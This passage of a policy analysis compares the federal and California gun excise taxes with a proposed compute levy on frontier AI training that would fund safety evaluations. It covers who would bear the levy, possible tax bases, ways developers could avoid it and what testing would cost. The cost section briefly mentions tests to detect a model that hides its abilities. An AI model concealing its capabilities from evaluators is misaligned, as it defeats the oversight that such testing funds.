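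The report also has some evidence from individual projects, such as a shooting range near Boise, Idaho, where annual use rose from 4,800 visitor-days in 2014 to 6,700 in 2018, during a period of heavy investment. Southwick hand-picked its examples from projects with good data, and some of the visitors would have gone shooting elsewhere. It is still reasonable to believe that the tax brings manufacturers some extra business, but nobody has a good estimate of how much.

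### California's tax for violence prevention

California's tax has much the same design as the federal one but a different purpose. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill that created it, Assembly Bill 28, in September 2023. According to Koseff's *Tax guns and ammo*, the bill was modeled on the federal wildlife levy and could raise an estimated $160 million a year. The money would pay for violence intervention, school safety, and taking guns from people who may not legally own them.

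Supporters defended AB 28 largely as a corrective tax, meant to address the social costs of guns. KQED's *New California Gun Laws Will Raise Taxes on Sales and Ban Firearms* reports Newsom's argument that gun violence already costs taxpayers a lot of money. He also called the measure "more of a sin tax", a phrase the dealers now quote against him in court. The Congressional Research Service has distinguished the federal tax from "sin" taxes such as those on alcohol and tobacco.

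#### The industry's response

The groups that praise the federal tax fought the California one. NSSF's *California Gov. Newsom Signs Into Law Multiple Anti-Industry Gun Control Bills* (2023) says that the federal money goes to wildlife, while the new tax "isn't for altruistic reasons". *Assembly Bill 28 was signed into law this week* (2023), from the hunting group California Waterfowl Association, objects that the tax does nothing for wildlife and wrongly implies that law-abiding sportsmen are responsible for gun crime. The second objection would apply to almost any corrective tax, because such a tax implies that the people who pay it are part of the problem.

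Both sides also described who bears the tax in terms that suited their case. Congressional Sportsmen's Foundation's *Governor Newsom Signs California Firearm and Ammunition Tax Bill into Law* (2023) argues that AB 28 is "inherently different" because the federal tax falls on manufacturers and the state's falls on the buyer. But AB 28 charges the seller, and buyers probably bear most of both taxes. Office of Assemblymember Jesse Gabriel's *Historic New Tax on Gun Industry Goes Into Effect in California* (2024) describes AB 28, which Gabriel wrote, as a tax on the industry's profits. The tax applies to sales receipts, however, so a dealer owes it even on a gun sold at a loss.

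#### The lawsuits

The National Rifle Association and other gun groups also challenged the tax in court on July 2, 2024, the day after it took effect, according to the docket in Michel & Associates' *Jaymes v. Maduros (Poway Weapons & Gear, Inc. v. CDTFA)*. The plaintiffs dropped that case the following spring so that dealers could first ask the state for refunds. After the state refused, Poway Weapons & Gear and a Sacramento gun range filed the current suit in August 2025.

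The dealers argue that the Second Amendment protects buying guns and that a state may not single out a constitutional right for a tax. In Sacramento County Superior Court's *Minute Order re Hearing on Demurrer* (2026), dated June 9, Judge Christopher Krueger rejected their complaint because it did not identify anyone whom the tax had burdened or discouraged from buying a gun. He let them file a new one, which they did on July 16, adding examples of how much the tax raises the price of popular guns.

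If the dealers challenging AB 28 are right that no special tax on guns is allowed, the federal tax that the industry celebrates could be illegal too. The judge noted that the dealers seemed to question the federal tax, but he could find no court opinion that did.

A separate suit by two other dealers has gone further through the courts. The California Department of Tax and Fee Administration's *Special Taxes Litigation Roster* (2026) records that on June 3 an appeals court upheld the dismissal of that suit, which the dealers had filed without first using the state's refund process. They have asked the California Supreme Court to review the decision. The roster also lists October 22, 2026 as the deadline for the last brief on whether the Poway complaint can proceed.

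Colorado voters approved a similar tax of 6.5% in November 2024. Bloomberg Tax's *California Excise Tax on Guns, Ammo Survives Legal Challenge* (2026) reports that when Judge Krueger ruled, no challenge to either state's tax had succeeded, and other states were considering their own. *Colorado's Defense of Gun Tax Gets Significant Setback in Court* (Knighton, 2026), from a pro-gun website, reports that in July a Colorado judge refused to drop a district attorney from the suit there. The headline overstates the ruling, which only keeps one defendant in the case.

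#### Bills in Congress

Members of Congress have also tried to use the federal tax for violence prevention. Representative Hank Johnson and Senator Elizabeth Warren introduced bills in the 2023–2024 Congress to raise it to 30% on guns and 50% on ammunition. According to the Congressional Research Service, 39% of the additional revenue would have gone to a fund for preventing and studying gun violence. The tax on a rifle that a manufacturer sells for $500 would have risen from $55 to $150, with about $37 of the increase going to that fund.

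Representative Danny Davis proposed a much smaller increase of half a percentage point, also for violence prevention. A 2022 bill from Representative Donald Beyer would have added a 1,000% tax on semiautomatic assault weapons and large-capacity magazines, to make them hard to afford without banning them. Congress passed none of these bills.

Several of the same organizations support an 11% tax for wildlife and oppose an 11% tax for violence prevention, and they give the use of the money as one of their reasons. We can't conclude that a tax's purpose alone decides how an industry receives it, because the two taxes differed in other ways. AB 28 added a new charge to an existing one and came from a governor whom gun owners already distrusted, whereas the 1937 Act redirected a tax that manufacturers were already paying. Most bills in Congress also fail, including popular ones. A compute levy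 would be a new charge, and its purpose would be more like AB 28's.

### Who would bear a compute levy

Frontier developers would pay the levy, but they would find it harder than gun makers do to pass on the cost. A manufacturer owes the gun tax on every rifle, so each additional sale costs it more and it raises its price. A developer would owe a levy on training once per model, regardless of how many people used it. The levy would not change the most profitable price for its chatbot, so a developer already charging that price would have no reason to raise it. The developer's investors would therefore bear most of the cost at first.

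Customers could bear more of the levy's cost later. If the levy led developers to train fewer or smaller models, customers would have less choice or wait longer for improvements, and weaker competition could raise prices. Chip makers and data center operators might also lose some business. But developers would struggle to raise prices if customers could switch to a similar model from a company that did not owe the levy.

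Gun makers can pass most of the firearms tax on to buyers and still take pride in paying it. AI developers would probably absorb more of the cost of a compute levy, which would give them a stronger reason to fight it and make it politically harder to enact.

### What developers would get for their money

Wildlife spending can increase demand for guns, but a developer that helps fund safety evaluations may have its own product delayed or blocked by them. Suppose a developer expects a new model to bring in $500 million a month, and an evaluator finds that it gives useful help with biological weapons. If fixing this takes two months, the developer loses $1 billion in sales, which could be many times its share of the levy. The main beneficiaries are the people the model might have harmed, most of whom are not its customers.

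Developers would still get some benefit, because a hospital or bank that cannot judge a model's safety may be more willing to buy one that outsiders have tested. Common tests would also save each developer from inventing its own, and from answering the same questions in a different form for every regulator and large customer.

The best argument that AI companies would benefit from the safety research they fund is probably that a disaster at one company would hurt all of them. Legislators frightened by one model could restrict every model, and customers might not distinguish careful developers from careless ones. American nuclear operators were in this position after the Three Mile Island accident in March 1979. By the end of that year they had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect their plants, and they still fund it.

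Each developer would prefer its competitors to pay for these shared benefits, which is an argument for making the levy compulsory. The same argument applies to guns, since a manufacturer that paid nothing would still profit from more deer. The nuclear operators run their institute themselves, so their example shows only that companies will pay for inspectors they control, whereas AI developers would not control independent evaluators.

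Trust is also a less dependable benefit for developers than more deer are for hunters. Customers have a reason to value an evaluation only if a model can fail it, so a developer that could gain trust by passing also risks losing it by failing. A well-known developer may already have its customers' trust and gain little from passing. A small company could gain more from a good result, or from using the published tests, while training too little to owe the levy. It would then benefit without paying, as birdwatchers do under Pittman-Robertson.

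Even a developer that fully understood its own interests would want less testing than the public needs. Suppose a $50 million testing program reduces the chance of a $100 billion disaster by 0.1 percentage points. It prevents $100 million of expected harm, so it is worth the money. But if the developer would bear only $10 billion of the damage before going bankrupt, the program is worth $10 million to the developer. The developer would refuse to pay for the program voluntarily, and it would be right to say that a levy to fund the program cost it more than it gained.

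### A benefit tax or a corrective tax

A compute levy would be partly a benefit tax, but the benefits to developers are too small and uneven to justify it on their own. If nearly everyone gains from safer AI, the benefit argument supports funding evaluators from general taxes instead, so that nearly everyone pays.

The reason to charge developers in particular is that they create the risk and earn money from the models, while other people would suffer much of the harm. This corrective justification is closer to that of AB 28 than to that of the Pittman-Robertson Act.

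The levy would still be an imperfect corrective tax, because it would be based on the cost of evaluation rather than the expected harm, and a developer could not lower its bill by making its models safer. Most of the correction would have to come from developers, customers and regulators acting on evaluators' findings.

Careful developers could object to the levy, much as California's gun dealers object to the state's gun tax. The dealers point out that only about 7% of guns used in violent crimes come from a licensed dealer, so the tax falls mostly on people who do no harm. Many of the other guns, though, were probably sold legally at retail before someone stole or resold them. The objection is easier to answer for AI, because nobody knows in advance which models are dangerous, and testing a safe model can cost as much as testing a dangerous one. A careful developer therefore creates part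 of the cost that the levy covers, even if its model turns out to be harmless.

Selling the levy to developers mainly as a benefit tax would be a mistake, because people who pay for a service expect to get it. Gun companies, for example, successfully pushed for more spending on shooting ranges. Developers who had accepted a levy to gain customer trust could reasonably ask for the money to fund more certificates that reassure customers and fewer attempts to break their models.

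An AI levy would also have fewer payers than the firearms tax. There are thousands of gun makers, although those that produce fewer than 50 guns a year are exempt. State wildlife agencies don't use the tax money to look for faults in the makers' guns. The AI levy would fall on only a handful of frontier developers. Each would be paying for close examination of its own models and would be large enough to lobby against the levy by itself.

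| | Federal gun tax | Compute levy |
|---|---|---|
| Who hands over the money | Thousands of gun and ammunition makers and importers | A handful of frontier developers |
| Who probably bears the cost | Mostly buyers, most of whom are not buying for hunting | Mostly developers' investors at first, and customers to some extent later |
| Who gains most | Hunters, other users of wild land, and some target shooters | The general public |
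| Effect on the payers' sales | More game and more ranges attract customers | A good result builds trust, and a bad one can delay or block a model |
| What recipients do with the payers' products | Nothing, since they manage wildlife and ranges | Test them for dangers |
| Main justification | Benefit, though weaker than in 1937 | Corrective, with some benefit to developers |

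## Choosing what to tax and who must pay it

Nobody can measure the risk that an AI model creates, so a levy has to tax developers on something that roughly tracks that risk. The gun tax has a simple base, the price at which a maker sells a finished gun. Even so, Congress and the tax authorities have needed many rules to stop makers from artificially lowering that price, and several of those rules would suit an AI levy.

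### The taxable price of a gun

The Alcohol and Tobacco Tax and Trade Bureau (TTB) collects the gun tax, and its *FAET Reference Guide* explains how a maker or importer works out what it owes. The tax is generally due when ownership passes to the buyer, even if the buyer never pays. The taxable price includes packaging and any mandatory warranty, but not delivery costs or the tax itself.

The tax on a $500 rifle is $55 if the maker adds the tax to its price. If the maker's invoice shows $500 with no separate line for the tax, TTB presumes that the $500 already includes it, so the taxable price is about $450 and the tax about $50. If the dealer sells the rifle for $700, a $55 tax is 7.9% of the shop price.

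The tax covers finished guns and ammunition but not spare parts or accessories. According to the Congressional Research Service, it also leaves out frames and receivers, the central pieces to which a gun's other parts attach. But a complete kit counts as a gun, and a maker cannot avoid the tax by shipping a rifle with a piece missing and sending the piece later. Small Arms Review, a trade magazine, reports that officials have consistently charged tax, penalties and interest on such sales.

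Exported guns are exempt from the tax. The armed forces, state and local governments, and nonprofit schools can also buy guns tax-free, although the military exemption applies only when a service buys directly from the maker with its own appropriated money. Makers of fewer than 50 guns a year are exempt too, but companies under common control count as one maker, so a firm can't avoid the tax by splitting production among companies it controls.

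The small-maker exemption disappears at the fiftieth gun, so a workshop selling $500 rifles owes nothing if it makes 49 and $2,750 if it makes 50. Exempting every maker's first 49 guns would cost some revenue but remove the jump.

### Sales within a company group

A maker could try to lower its tax by selling rifles cheaply to a distributor it owns, which would then charge shops the full price. The U.S. Code's *Definition of price* prevents this by basing the tax on a "constructive sale price" instead of the price the two companies agreed on. If the distributor regularly sells to independent shops but not to wholesalers, the constructive price is normally 90% of its lowest regular price to those shops. If the maker charges its distributor $300 and the distributor charges shops $500, the taxable price is $450, and the tax is about $50 instead of $33.

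Where makers in an industry normally sell through independent wholesalers, officials can calculate the taxable price by subtracting the wholesalers' usual margin from the price a maker's affiliate charges shops. In an example from a federal regulation reproduced by CustomsMobile, the affiliate charges $15 for an article. Independent wholesalers buy comparable articles for $12 and sell them for $16, a margin of 25% of their selling price. Taking 25% off the affiliate's $15 gives a taxable price of $11.25.

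Companies can be affiliates in practice without one owning the other. The IRS's *Intercompany Sales; Common Control in Fact* (1982) concerns an importer that sold all its guns to a second company. One family held just over half of the importer and all of the buyer, and the companies shared premises, officers and staff. The IRS, which then ran the gun tax, decided they were under common control and that the importer could not rely on the price it had charged.

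Manufacturers can contest the price the IRS uses to calculate their tax. The IRS's *Intercompany Sales; Rebuttal of Constructive Sale Price* (1989) followed a court decision that let a manufacturer use industry data and expert testimony to show that its own price was fair. A tax based on prices will always produce some such disputes, and AI companies could afford to pursue them for years.

### When there is no sale to tax

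Under *26 USC 4218*, a gun maker that keeps a gun for its own use, for example to arm its security guards or as a demonstration model, owes tax as if it had sold the gun. The tax is based on the price manufacturers ordinarily charge for such guns. Articles used to make another taxable article are exempt, so the government doesn't tax the same thing twice.

This rule matters more for AI than for guns, because AI companies routinely use what they make instead of selling it. Google trains models on chips it designs, in data centers it owns. A developer that buys chips can train on them for years after a single purchase. Developers usually don't sell their finished models either. They keep them on servers they control and charge customers for access. A levy on model sales would raise almost nothing, and a levy on rented computing power would miss many of the largest training runs.

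Faivre and Cen also point out that a large firm could avoid a tax on bought computing power by building its own data centers, and they argue that taxing internal use would make sense only as a fixed charge per unit. Given the gun law, their argument seems slightly too strong, because officials could assign a price to a developer's own chip-hours based on what cloud companies charge for similar ones. But rental prices vary with the length of the contract, and hardly anyone rents out 100,000 connected chips at a time, so the assigned price would be open to challenge. A fixed charge per operation would avoid this problem because it doesn't depend on a price. Congress could make the levy due when a developer performs the training, whoever owns the machines.

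### What a levy could charge for

A tax to fund oversight can apply to any activity that creates a need for it, and Faivre and Cen give frontier training compute as an example. Some of the main alternatives are easier to measure, but most are less closely connected to dangerous models.

| Tax base | Ease of measurement | Likely payers | Easiest way to avoid it | Fit with risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
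| Chips at sale or import | High, from invoices and customs records | Chip makers and importers | Use the chips abroad, or claim an exempt use | Weak, since the same chips do a lot of ordinary work |
| Rented chip-hours | High, from cloud bills | Cloud companies or their customers | Own the data center | Weak, for the same reason |
| Training operations above a threshold | Medium, from computer logs and model designs | A handful of developers | Split runs, copy another model, or train abroad | Fairly good, but misses gains made after training |
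| Training spending | Medium, because accounts mix it with other costs | A handful of developers | Relabel costs, or buy from an affiliate | Medium, since efficient training pays less |
| Model parameters | High, if the developer discloses the design | Developers of large models | Train a smaller model for longer | Weak |
| Tokens served | Low without access to the model | Companies that sell access to models | Run a model privately | Follows public use but misses training |
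| Revenue | High, from audited accounts | Large companies of many kinds | Assign AI income to other products | Weak, since an unreleased model earns nothing |

Electricity could also be taxed, because utilities already meter it, but meter readings don't show whether a data center is training a model or streaming films.

#### Chips and the 2026 tariff

Chips are easy to tax because they are physical objects that come from a few makers and mostly enter the United States through customs. The government already taxes some of them. Reuters' *Trump imposes 25% tariff on imports of some advanced computing chips* (2026) reports that a tariff announced on January 14 covers chips such as Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. President Trump imposed it on national security grounds after the Commerce Secretary sent him a report on chip imports, according to the Federal Register's *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors,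 Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026).

But the tariff barely affects American AI training. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) lists exemptions for chips used in U.S. data centers, research and development, repairs, startups and the public sector, among others. Hsiao (2026) reports in *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports* that importers paid little or no tariff on $143.2 billion of computer processing units brought into the country in the first half of 2026. At the full 25%, they would have owed about $36 billion, more than 40 times what states received from the gun tax that fiscal year, although they would certainly have bought less.

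The data center exemption may not last. A government review that could end it was due on July 1, but *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch* (Stan, 2026) found in late August that the government had still not published it. The exemption remained under review on October 23, according to *Applying Semiconductor and Server Tariffs to Data Centers* (CCIA, 2026). CCIA, a technology trade group, wants to keep the exemption and extend it to data centers below 100 megawatts, which do not qualify now. It estimates that a 25% tariff on chips and servers would amount to a 15.6% tax on building data centers and cost the country about $180 billion a year in investment and output. CCIA has an interest in producing a large figure, but a tax near that rate would clearly do much more than pay for model testing.

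In August 2025, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from certain chips sold to China in return for export licenses. The deal is a poor precedent for a levy on American developers because it charges for chips that leave the country. It is also legally doubtful, since the Constitution forbids Congress from taxing exports.

If the levy fell on chips, its drafter would have to choose between a fixed charge per unit and a percentage of the price. Census figures cited by CCIA show that the number of processing units imported from Mexico fell by 9% between 2019 and 2025, while their average value rose three and a half times. A fixed charge on those imports would therefore have raised slightly less in 2025 than in 2019, while a percentage of the price would have raised at least three times as much. Neither method would distinguish chips used to train frontier models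 from chips used to recommend videos.

#### Chip-hours

Cloud companies bill for chips by the hour, so a tax on rented chip-hours could use existing records. It would cover both training and everyday use of models, but it would exempt firms with their own data centers. Its other main weakness is that some chips do more computing per hour than others. A flat hourly charge would therefore favor firms with the newest chips, usually those at the frontier.

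#### Tokens

Language models read and write text in pieces called tokens, each a short word or part of a longer one. Developers commonly charge customers by the token. Irwin and colleagues propose adding a percentage tax to that charge, and the company selling access would pay the tax to the government. A 10% tax would raise 10 cents on a dollar's worth of tokens.

One proposed tax on AI use would apply only to final consumption, so a chatbot that one business sold to another would be exempt. AI companies with revenue below a threshold would also be exempt. Rates would vary between families of models, partly because the same sentence can take many more tokens in one language than in another. Each country would collect the tax where customers used the model, so a country with no AI developers of its own could still receive revenue.

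Enforcement would depend heavily on cloud companies, which run many models on developers' behalf. A cloud company would first try to verify the number of tokens from its own records, without looking inside the model. If that failed, it would apply a standard charge based on average use of that type of model. As a last resort, the developer would have to show outside auditors how the model had generated its output. Irwin and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have not yet solved the problems in the first two steps, so a government adopting the tax today would need the third, most intrusive step. They also offer no ready solution for companies that download a model and run it on their own machines, though they suggest research on registering and monitoring advanced chips.

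Irwin and colleagues consider a tax on operations one of the most serious alternatives to their own token tax. They accept that it may be easier to audit but object that it tracks economic value poorly. If a developer halves the operations needed to produce 1,000 tokens, its tax on operations halves too, even though those tokens can replace just as much human work. They argue that the token tax would stay the same, but this is true only if the price stays the same, because they define their tax as a percentage of the bill. If competition made the developer pass on its savings by halving its prices, the token tax would also halve.

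Their proposal is meant to replace lost tax revenue, and it suits that purpose better than funding safety tests. Faivre and Cen point out that a tax on tokens would mostly miss training and development. A developer could train a dangerous model, use it only internally, and owe nothing. The exemption for business customers would shrink the tax base further, because companies are among the heaviest users of AI. A token tax could still supplement a training levy, as Irwin and colleagues suggest, because its revenue would grow when developers improved their models through heavier use rather than larger training runs.

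#### Parameters, spending and revenue

Leahey, a tax lawyer, proposes charging for each parameter in an AI model (the numbers that a developer adjusts during training) and putting the money in a national investment fund. He compares the charge to Alaska's tax on oil, because he sees AI models as extracting value from knowledge that belongs to everyone. The rate would start at "millionths or billionths of a penny per parameter", and he expects each large model to bring in tens or hundreds of millions of dollars.

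The arithmetic of Leahey's parameter tax doesn't work. At the highest rate Leahey suggests, a millionth of a penny per parameter, a developer would owe $10,000 on a trillion-parameter model. Raising $10 million from that model would require a rate 1,000 times higher, or a thousandth of a penny per parameter. The rate is easy to correct, but taxing parameters is a more serious problem because a developer can often match a large model by training a smaller one on more data. The tax would reward developers for doing so without making anyone safer.

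Training spending suits a safety levy better, because it includes people and data as well as machines. New York's proposed bill on licensed examiners uses a $1 billion threshold for training spending to determine which developers it covers. Training spending works better as a threshold than as a tax base, because a company needs only a rough total to know that it has spent more than $1 billion, while a percentage tax would require an exact one. Developers would argue about how much of an engineer's salary, or of a data center's construction cost, belonged to a particular model.

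Revenue is the simplest tax base to audit, but it is probably the least closely related to risk. A profitable company would pay tax on sales of an old, well-tested model, while a startup training its first frontier model might pay nothing. New York sensibly uses revenue to exempt small firms.

### Counting the operations in a training run

The number of computing operations used to train a model best fits the levy's purpose, but no meter displays it. Developers can estimate it from the model's design or from the machines that trained it.

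The design method starts from a rule of thumb for dense models, which use all their parameters on every token. Running a token through the model takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as many operations again, which makes six in all:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For example, a dense model with 10^12 parameters and 2 × 10^13 training tokens would take about 1.2 × 10^26 operations, just above New York's threshold of 10^26. Many modern models are not dense and use only some of their parameters for each token. If this model used a tenth of them, the count would fall to 1.2 × 10^25, well below the threshold. A law that multiplied by the total number of parameters would overcharge the developer by a factor of ten.

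The hardware method multiplies the number of chips by their speed and the time they ran, then adjusts for the time they spent waiting for data or for one another. Nvidia's H200 can perform about 10^15 operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic often used for training. At 40% of that speed, it would do 1.44 × 10^18 operations an hour, so 10^26 operations would take about 69 million chip-hours. The newer B200 is rated at about 2.25 × 10^15 operations a second and would need about 31 million chip-hours at the same 40%. A hundred thousand B200s could finish in about 13 days. These figures are illustrative, because real runs achieve different fractions of the top speed.

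Developers would have a reason to understate that fraction. If a developer used 69 million H200 hours at 40% but reported 30%, its count would drop to about 7.5 × 10^25 and appear to be under the threshold. Requiring both calculations would help, since a false figure in one should make the two results disagree, but someone would still have to audit the underlying records.

The law also has to say what kind of operation counts. The New York State Senate's text counts both integer and floating-point operations at any precision, so a developer can't reduce its count by switching to simpler 8-bit arithmetic. That switch lets the same chip do about twice as many operations a second, so a charge per chip-hour would give developers a discount for making it.

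### Who counts as the developer

One company may design a model, another may own the chips used to train it, and a third may improve the result. Gun makers have similar arrangements, and TTB's rules for them are a useful starting point for deciding who must pay the levy.

When one company builds guns under contract for another, the customer can be the taxpayer if it supplies the material, keeps the patent rights and ownership of the product, and controls production and distribution. By the same reasoning, a developer that rents chips should owe the levy if it supplies the data and software, directs the training and keeps the finished model. The cloud company would confirm the amount of computing but would not owe the levy. This also means that the company whose decisions determine what needs testing pays the levy.

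Companies that adapt someone else's model resemble gunsmiths. A gunsmith who repairs a customer's rifle owes no tax, but one who owns the gun and changes it enough to produce a different taxable article counts as a manufacturer. The European Commission makes a similar distinction for AI. Under its 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies a general-purpose model generally counts as the provider of a new one if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute.

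A simpler levy could charge each company only for the operations it performs itself, above an allowance. A hospital that used 10^22 operations to adapt a model to medical notes would owe nothing, and the original developer would already have paid for the original training. The allowance would also address Faivre and Cen's worry that taxing every form of training would discourage companies from usefully adapting models to their own needs.

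Legislators would also have to decide whether public bodies and universities should pay. The gun tax exempts nonprofit schools and government buyers, and New York's AI law exempts the state's accredited universities when they do academic research. Exempting universities from a levy would give up little revenue at present, because few can afford a training run of 10^26 operations. But a frontier model that a government commissioned from a private developer could be as dangerous as a commercial one, so exempting it from the levy should not also exempt it from testing.

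### Ways to shrink the bill

A compute levy would give developers a strong incentive to find cheaper ways of getting the same model. Some, such as more efficient training, would be harmless or even welcome. Others would only keep compute from being counted for the levy, leaving the danger unchanged.

#### Splitting a run

A developer could try to stay under a threshold of 10^26 operations by training a model with 9 × 10^25, then resuming later with another 9 × 10^25 under a new name. New York's law addresses this by adding the compute used for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes to that of the original run. Under a levy with this rule, the developer would owe tax on the finished model, just as a manufacturer owes tax on a complete rifle shipped in two boxes.

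It could also divide the work between companies. New York defines a "person" to include a group acting in concert, and a levy could add the gun tax's rule that companies under common control share one exemption. The 1982 ruling shows that ownership alone is too narrow a test, because two firms with the same managers and staff can cooperate without a shared parent.

If the levy counts compute by model, a developer could still avoid it by training several separate models, each below the threshold, and building a product that sends each question to the most suitable one. An annual allowance for the whole company would close this gap. With an allowance of 10^26 operations, a developer that trained two unrelated models of 9 × 10^25 operations each in one year would have a total of 1.8 × 10^26 and owe the levy on the excess 8 × 10^25. The allowance would also avoid the fiftieth-gun problem, because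 a developer that slightly exceeded it would owe only on the excess.

Under this approach, a company training many small, harmless models could owe the levy while a rival training one moderately dangerous model did not. A developer could also spread a long training run over two calendar years to use two allowances, unless the law added up operations on the same model across years. Unconnected companies could each train part of a system and publish their parts for someone else to combine.

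Any fixed allowance will also become outdated. As chips improve, many more firms will be able to afford 10^26 operations, and a levy intended for a handful of developers could cover hundreds. Congress could instead set the allowance each year at, say, a tenth of the largest run reported in the previous year. But a model that would have been at the frontier two years earlier could then escape the levy and still be able to help someone build a weapon.

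#### Learning from an existing model

In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher". The student can acquire much of the teacher's ability with a tiny fraction of the compute. If a dense teacher with 10^12 parameters generates 10^12 tokens of training material, at about two operations per parameter per token, that takes 2 × 10^24 operations. Training a student with 10^11 parameters on that material takes another 6 × 10^23. The total is about 2% of the 1.2 × 10^26 operations used to train the teacher in the earlier example.

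New York's definitions have no specific rule for distillation. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 operations. The Act's explanatory text counts synthetic data generation toward that total, along with initial training and fine-tuning. A levy that copied this rule would count the compute the teacher model used to generate data as part of the student model's taxable compute, but the student in the example would still be far below either threshold.

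This is less serious for a tax than for a safety rule. If the same developer made both models, it has already paid for the teacher, and charging the teacher's full training compute again for every student would tax the same work repeatedly. The fund loses money when the teacher's developer never paid, most likely because it trained the teacher abroad. If the student's developer had used such a teacher extensively, the levy could also charge it for the teacher's training. That would be difficult to enforce against a developer that secretly collected the teacher's answers through ordinary customer accounts. The student would also need its own testing, whether or not it raised any revenue.

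#### Moving work after the main run

Developers now do a lot of training after a model's initial training on text. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts many problems, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the parameters to make successful attempts more likely. A levy that counted reinforcement learning, as New York's threshold does, should also count the compute used to generate the attempts, which a developer might otherwise describe as ordinary use of the model.

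Safety training also happens at this stage, and the levy would apply to it at the same rate as to everything else. An exemption would be hard to confine to safety work, because the same training session can make a model both more obedient and more capable, and developers would have good reason to call as much of their training as possible safety work.

A harder problem is that a finished model can often do better if it spends longer reasoning about each question. This involves no training, so a training levy would collect nothing from it. Congress could also tax inference, the running of finished models, but ordinary customers would soon account for most of the taxed computation. The illustrative model with 10^12 parameters uses about 2 × 10^12 operations per token, so it would reach 10^26 operations after handling 50 trillion tokens. Most of those tokens might come from everyday requests,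 such as recipes and homework help. A modest token tax could cover this use at lower cost to each customer, and evaluators could test models with long reasoning times regardless of how much tax the developer had paid. Neither measure would cover a company that used a powerful model privately to improve its next one, unless the law also taxed very large internal workloads.

#### Training abroad

A developer can rent a data center in another country more easily than a gun maker can move a factory. The gun tax covers foreign guns by charging importers on the same terms as domestic makers. If a customs broker handles the import, the company that caused the guns to enter the country owes the tax. An AI levy needs a different trigger, because people in one country can use a model trained in another without the model crossing the border.

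New York's law applies to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state. The EU's AI Act covers providers that put models on the European market, wherever they are based. A federal levy could follow these examples and charge for the training of any frontier model when its developer first offered it to American customers. The developer would get a credit for any similar levy paid elsewhere. American developers would then gain little by training abroad if they still wanted to sell at home.

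A compute levy should not refund the tax on exports, as the gun tax does. The refund makes sense for guns because a rifle sold in Canada has little effect on American wildlife. But a model trained in Texas for foreign customers still needs testing, and it could be stolen or cause harm in the United States before anyone abroad has used it.

The rule would miss foreign developers that sell nothing in the United States, including those that publish their models for anyone to download. Congress could charge an American cloud company that offered such a model to its customers, but the company might have no record of how much compute had gone into it. The company might also stop offering the model if the levy cost more than the model was worth to it, and its customers could then download the same model for free.

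## Setting the rate and estimating the yield

Congress sets the gun tax rates and last changed one of them in 1954. Wildlife agencies therefore get 10% or 11% of what gun makers sell, whatever conservation costs. Revenue can rise by hundreds of millions of dollars when a pandemic makes people buy guns, but it doesn't rise when a disease kills deer. A fixed-rate compute levy would have the same weakness, probably to a greater degree, because spending on AI training changes much faster than spending on guns. It would be better to work out what evaluation costs first, then choose a rate that covers it.

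### How gun tax receipts rose and fell

| Fiscal year | Receipts ($ millions) | Change from previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 646.8 | |
| 2019 | 613.1 | −5% |
| 2020 | 821.0 | +34% |
| 2021 | 1,214.5 | +48% |
| 2022 | 1,184.5 | −2% |
| 2023 | 946.0 | −20% |
| 2024 | 943.0 | 0% |
| 2025 | 800.7 | −15% |

Receipts almost doubled between fiscal 2019 and 2021. The Congressional Research Service attributes most of the 2020 increase to people buying more guns during the pandemic, based on the number of background checks. People bought slightly fewer guns in 2021 than in 2020, but prices rose sharply, and a percentage tax raises more per sale when prices rise.

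By fiscal 2025 receipts had fallen 34% from their peak. Handguns accounted for the largest part of the decline, as revenue from the tax on them fell from about $437 million to $264 million. Receipts have still grown faster than the economy over the long run, averaging 6.2% a year since fiscal 1991 compared with 4.8%. But a wildlife agency that hired biologists based on the 2021 receipts would have had about a third less to pay them with four years later.

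### Why the Treasury gains less than the tax raises

An excise tax reduces what the government collects from other taxes. If a gun maker pays $100 in excise tax and can't raise its prices, it earns $100 less profit and owes less income tax. If it cuts wages instead, its workers pay less income and payroll tax. Even if customers bear the whole cost, they have $100 less to spend at other businesses, which then earn less and owe less tax.

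The staff of the Joint Committee on Taxation, who estimate for Congress how much a tax bill would raise, usually subtract about 25% from an excise tax's expected revenue to allow for the resulting drop in income and payroll taxes. The exact figure depends on income tax law. *New Income and Payroll Tax Offsets to Changes in Excise Tax Revenues* (2021) projected that the reduction would return to nearly 25% after 2025, when some temporary tax provisions were due to expire. Congress has since extended many of them, so the reduction for a new levy might be a little smaller.

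The wildlife fund still gets an amount equal to the full receipts, and the rest of the federal budget absorbs the loss. But the loss would matter when Congress debated a compute levy, because official estimates would show a levy that raised $100 million and spent all of it adding about $25 million to the deficit. To spend $100 million without adding to the deficit, Congress would have to raise about $133 million or find the difference elsewhere.

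### What evaluation might cost

The cost of evaluation depends first on how many models need testing. According to Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on the industry, the first known model trained with more than 10^26 operations was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025. If the trend continued, there would be about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Thirty models by the start of 2027 is about 15 a year, and since the number is rising, a near-term budget should allow for about 20.

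Suppose that ten people test each model for three months, and that each person costs $500,000 a year including benefits and overheads. That is expensive for a public body, but AI developers are competing for the same people. Testing 20 models a year would take 50 people and cost $25 million. Another 80 people could develop new tests, such as ways to detect a model that hides its abilities, for $40 million a year.

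Evaluators also need to use the models, often for long tasks. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a company profile for investors, describes an experiment in September 2026 in which about 950 of Anthropic's AI agents searched biological data for 21 hours, using 210 million tokens. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 model costs up to $50 per million tokens, so a customer would pay at most $10,500 for an experiment of that size. With $1 million per model, evaluators could run about 95 of them at that price.

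| Item | Assumption | Annual cost |
|---|---|---|
| Testing teams | 20 models, ten people for three months each | $25 million |
| Developing new tests | 80 people | $40 million |
| Use of developers' models | 20 billion tokens for each model tested | $20 million |
| Rented chips for research | 2.5 million chip-hours at $2 | $5 million |
| Secure offices, outside specialists and administration | A rough allowance | $10 million |
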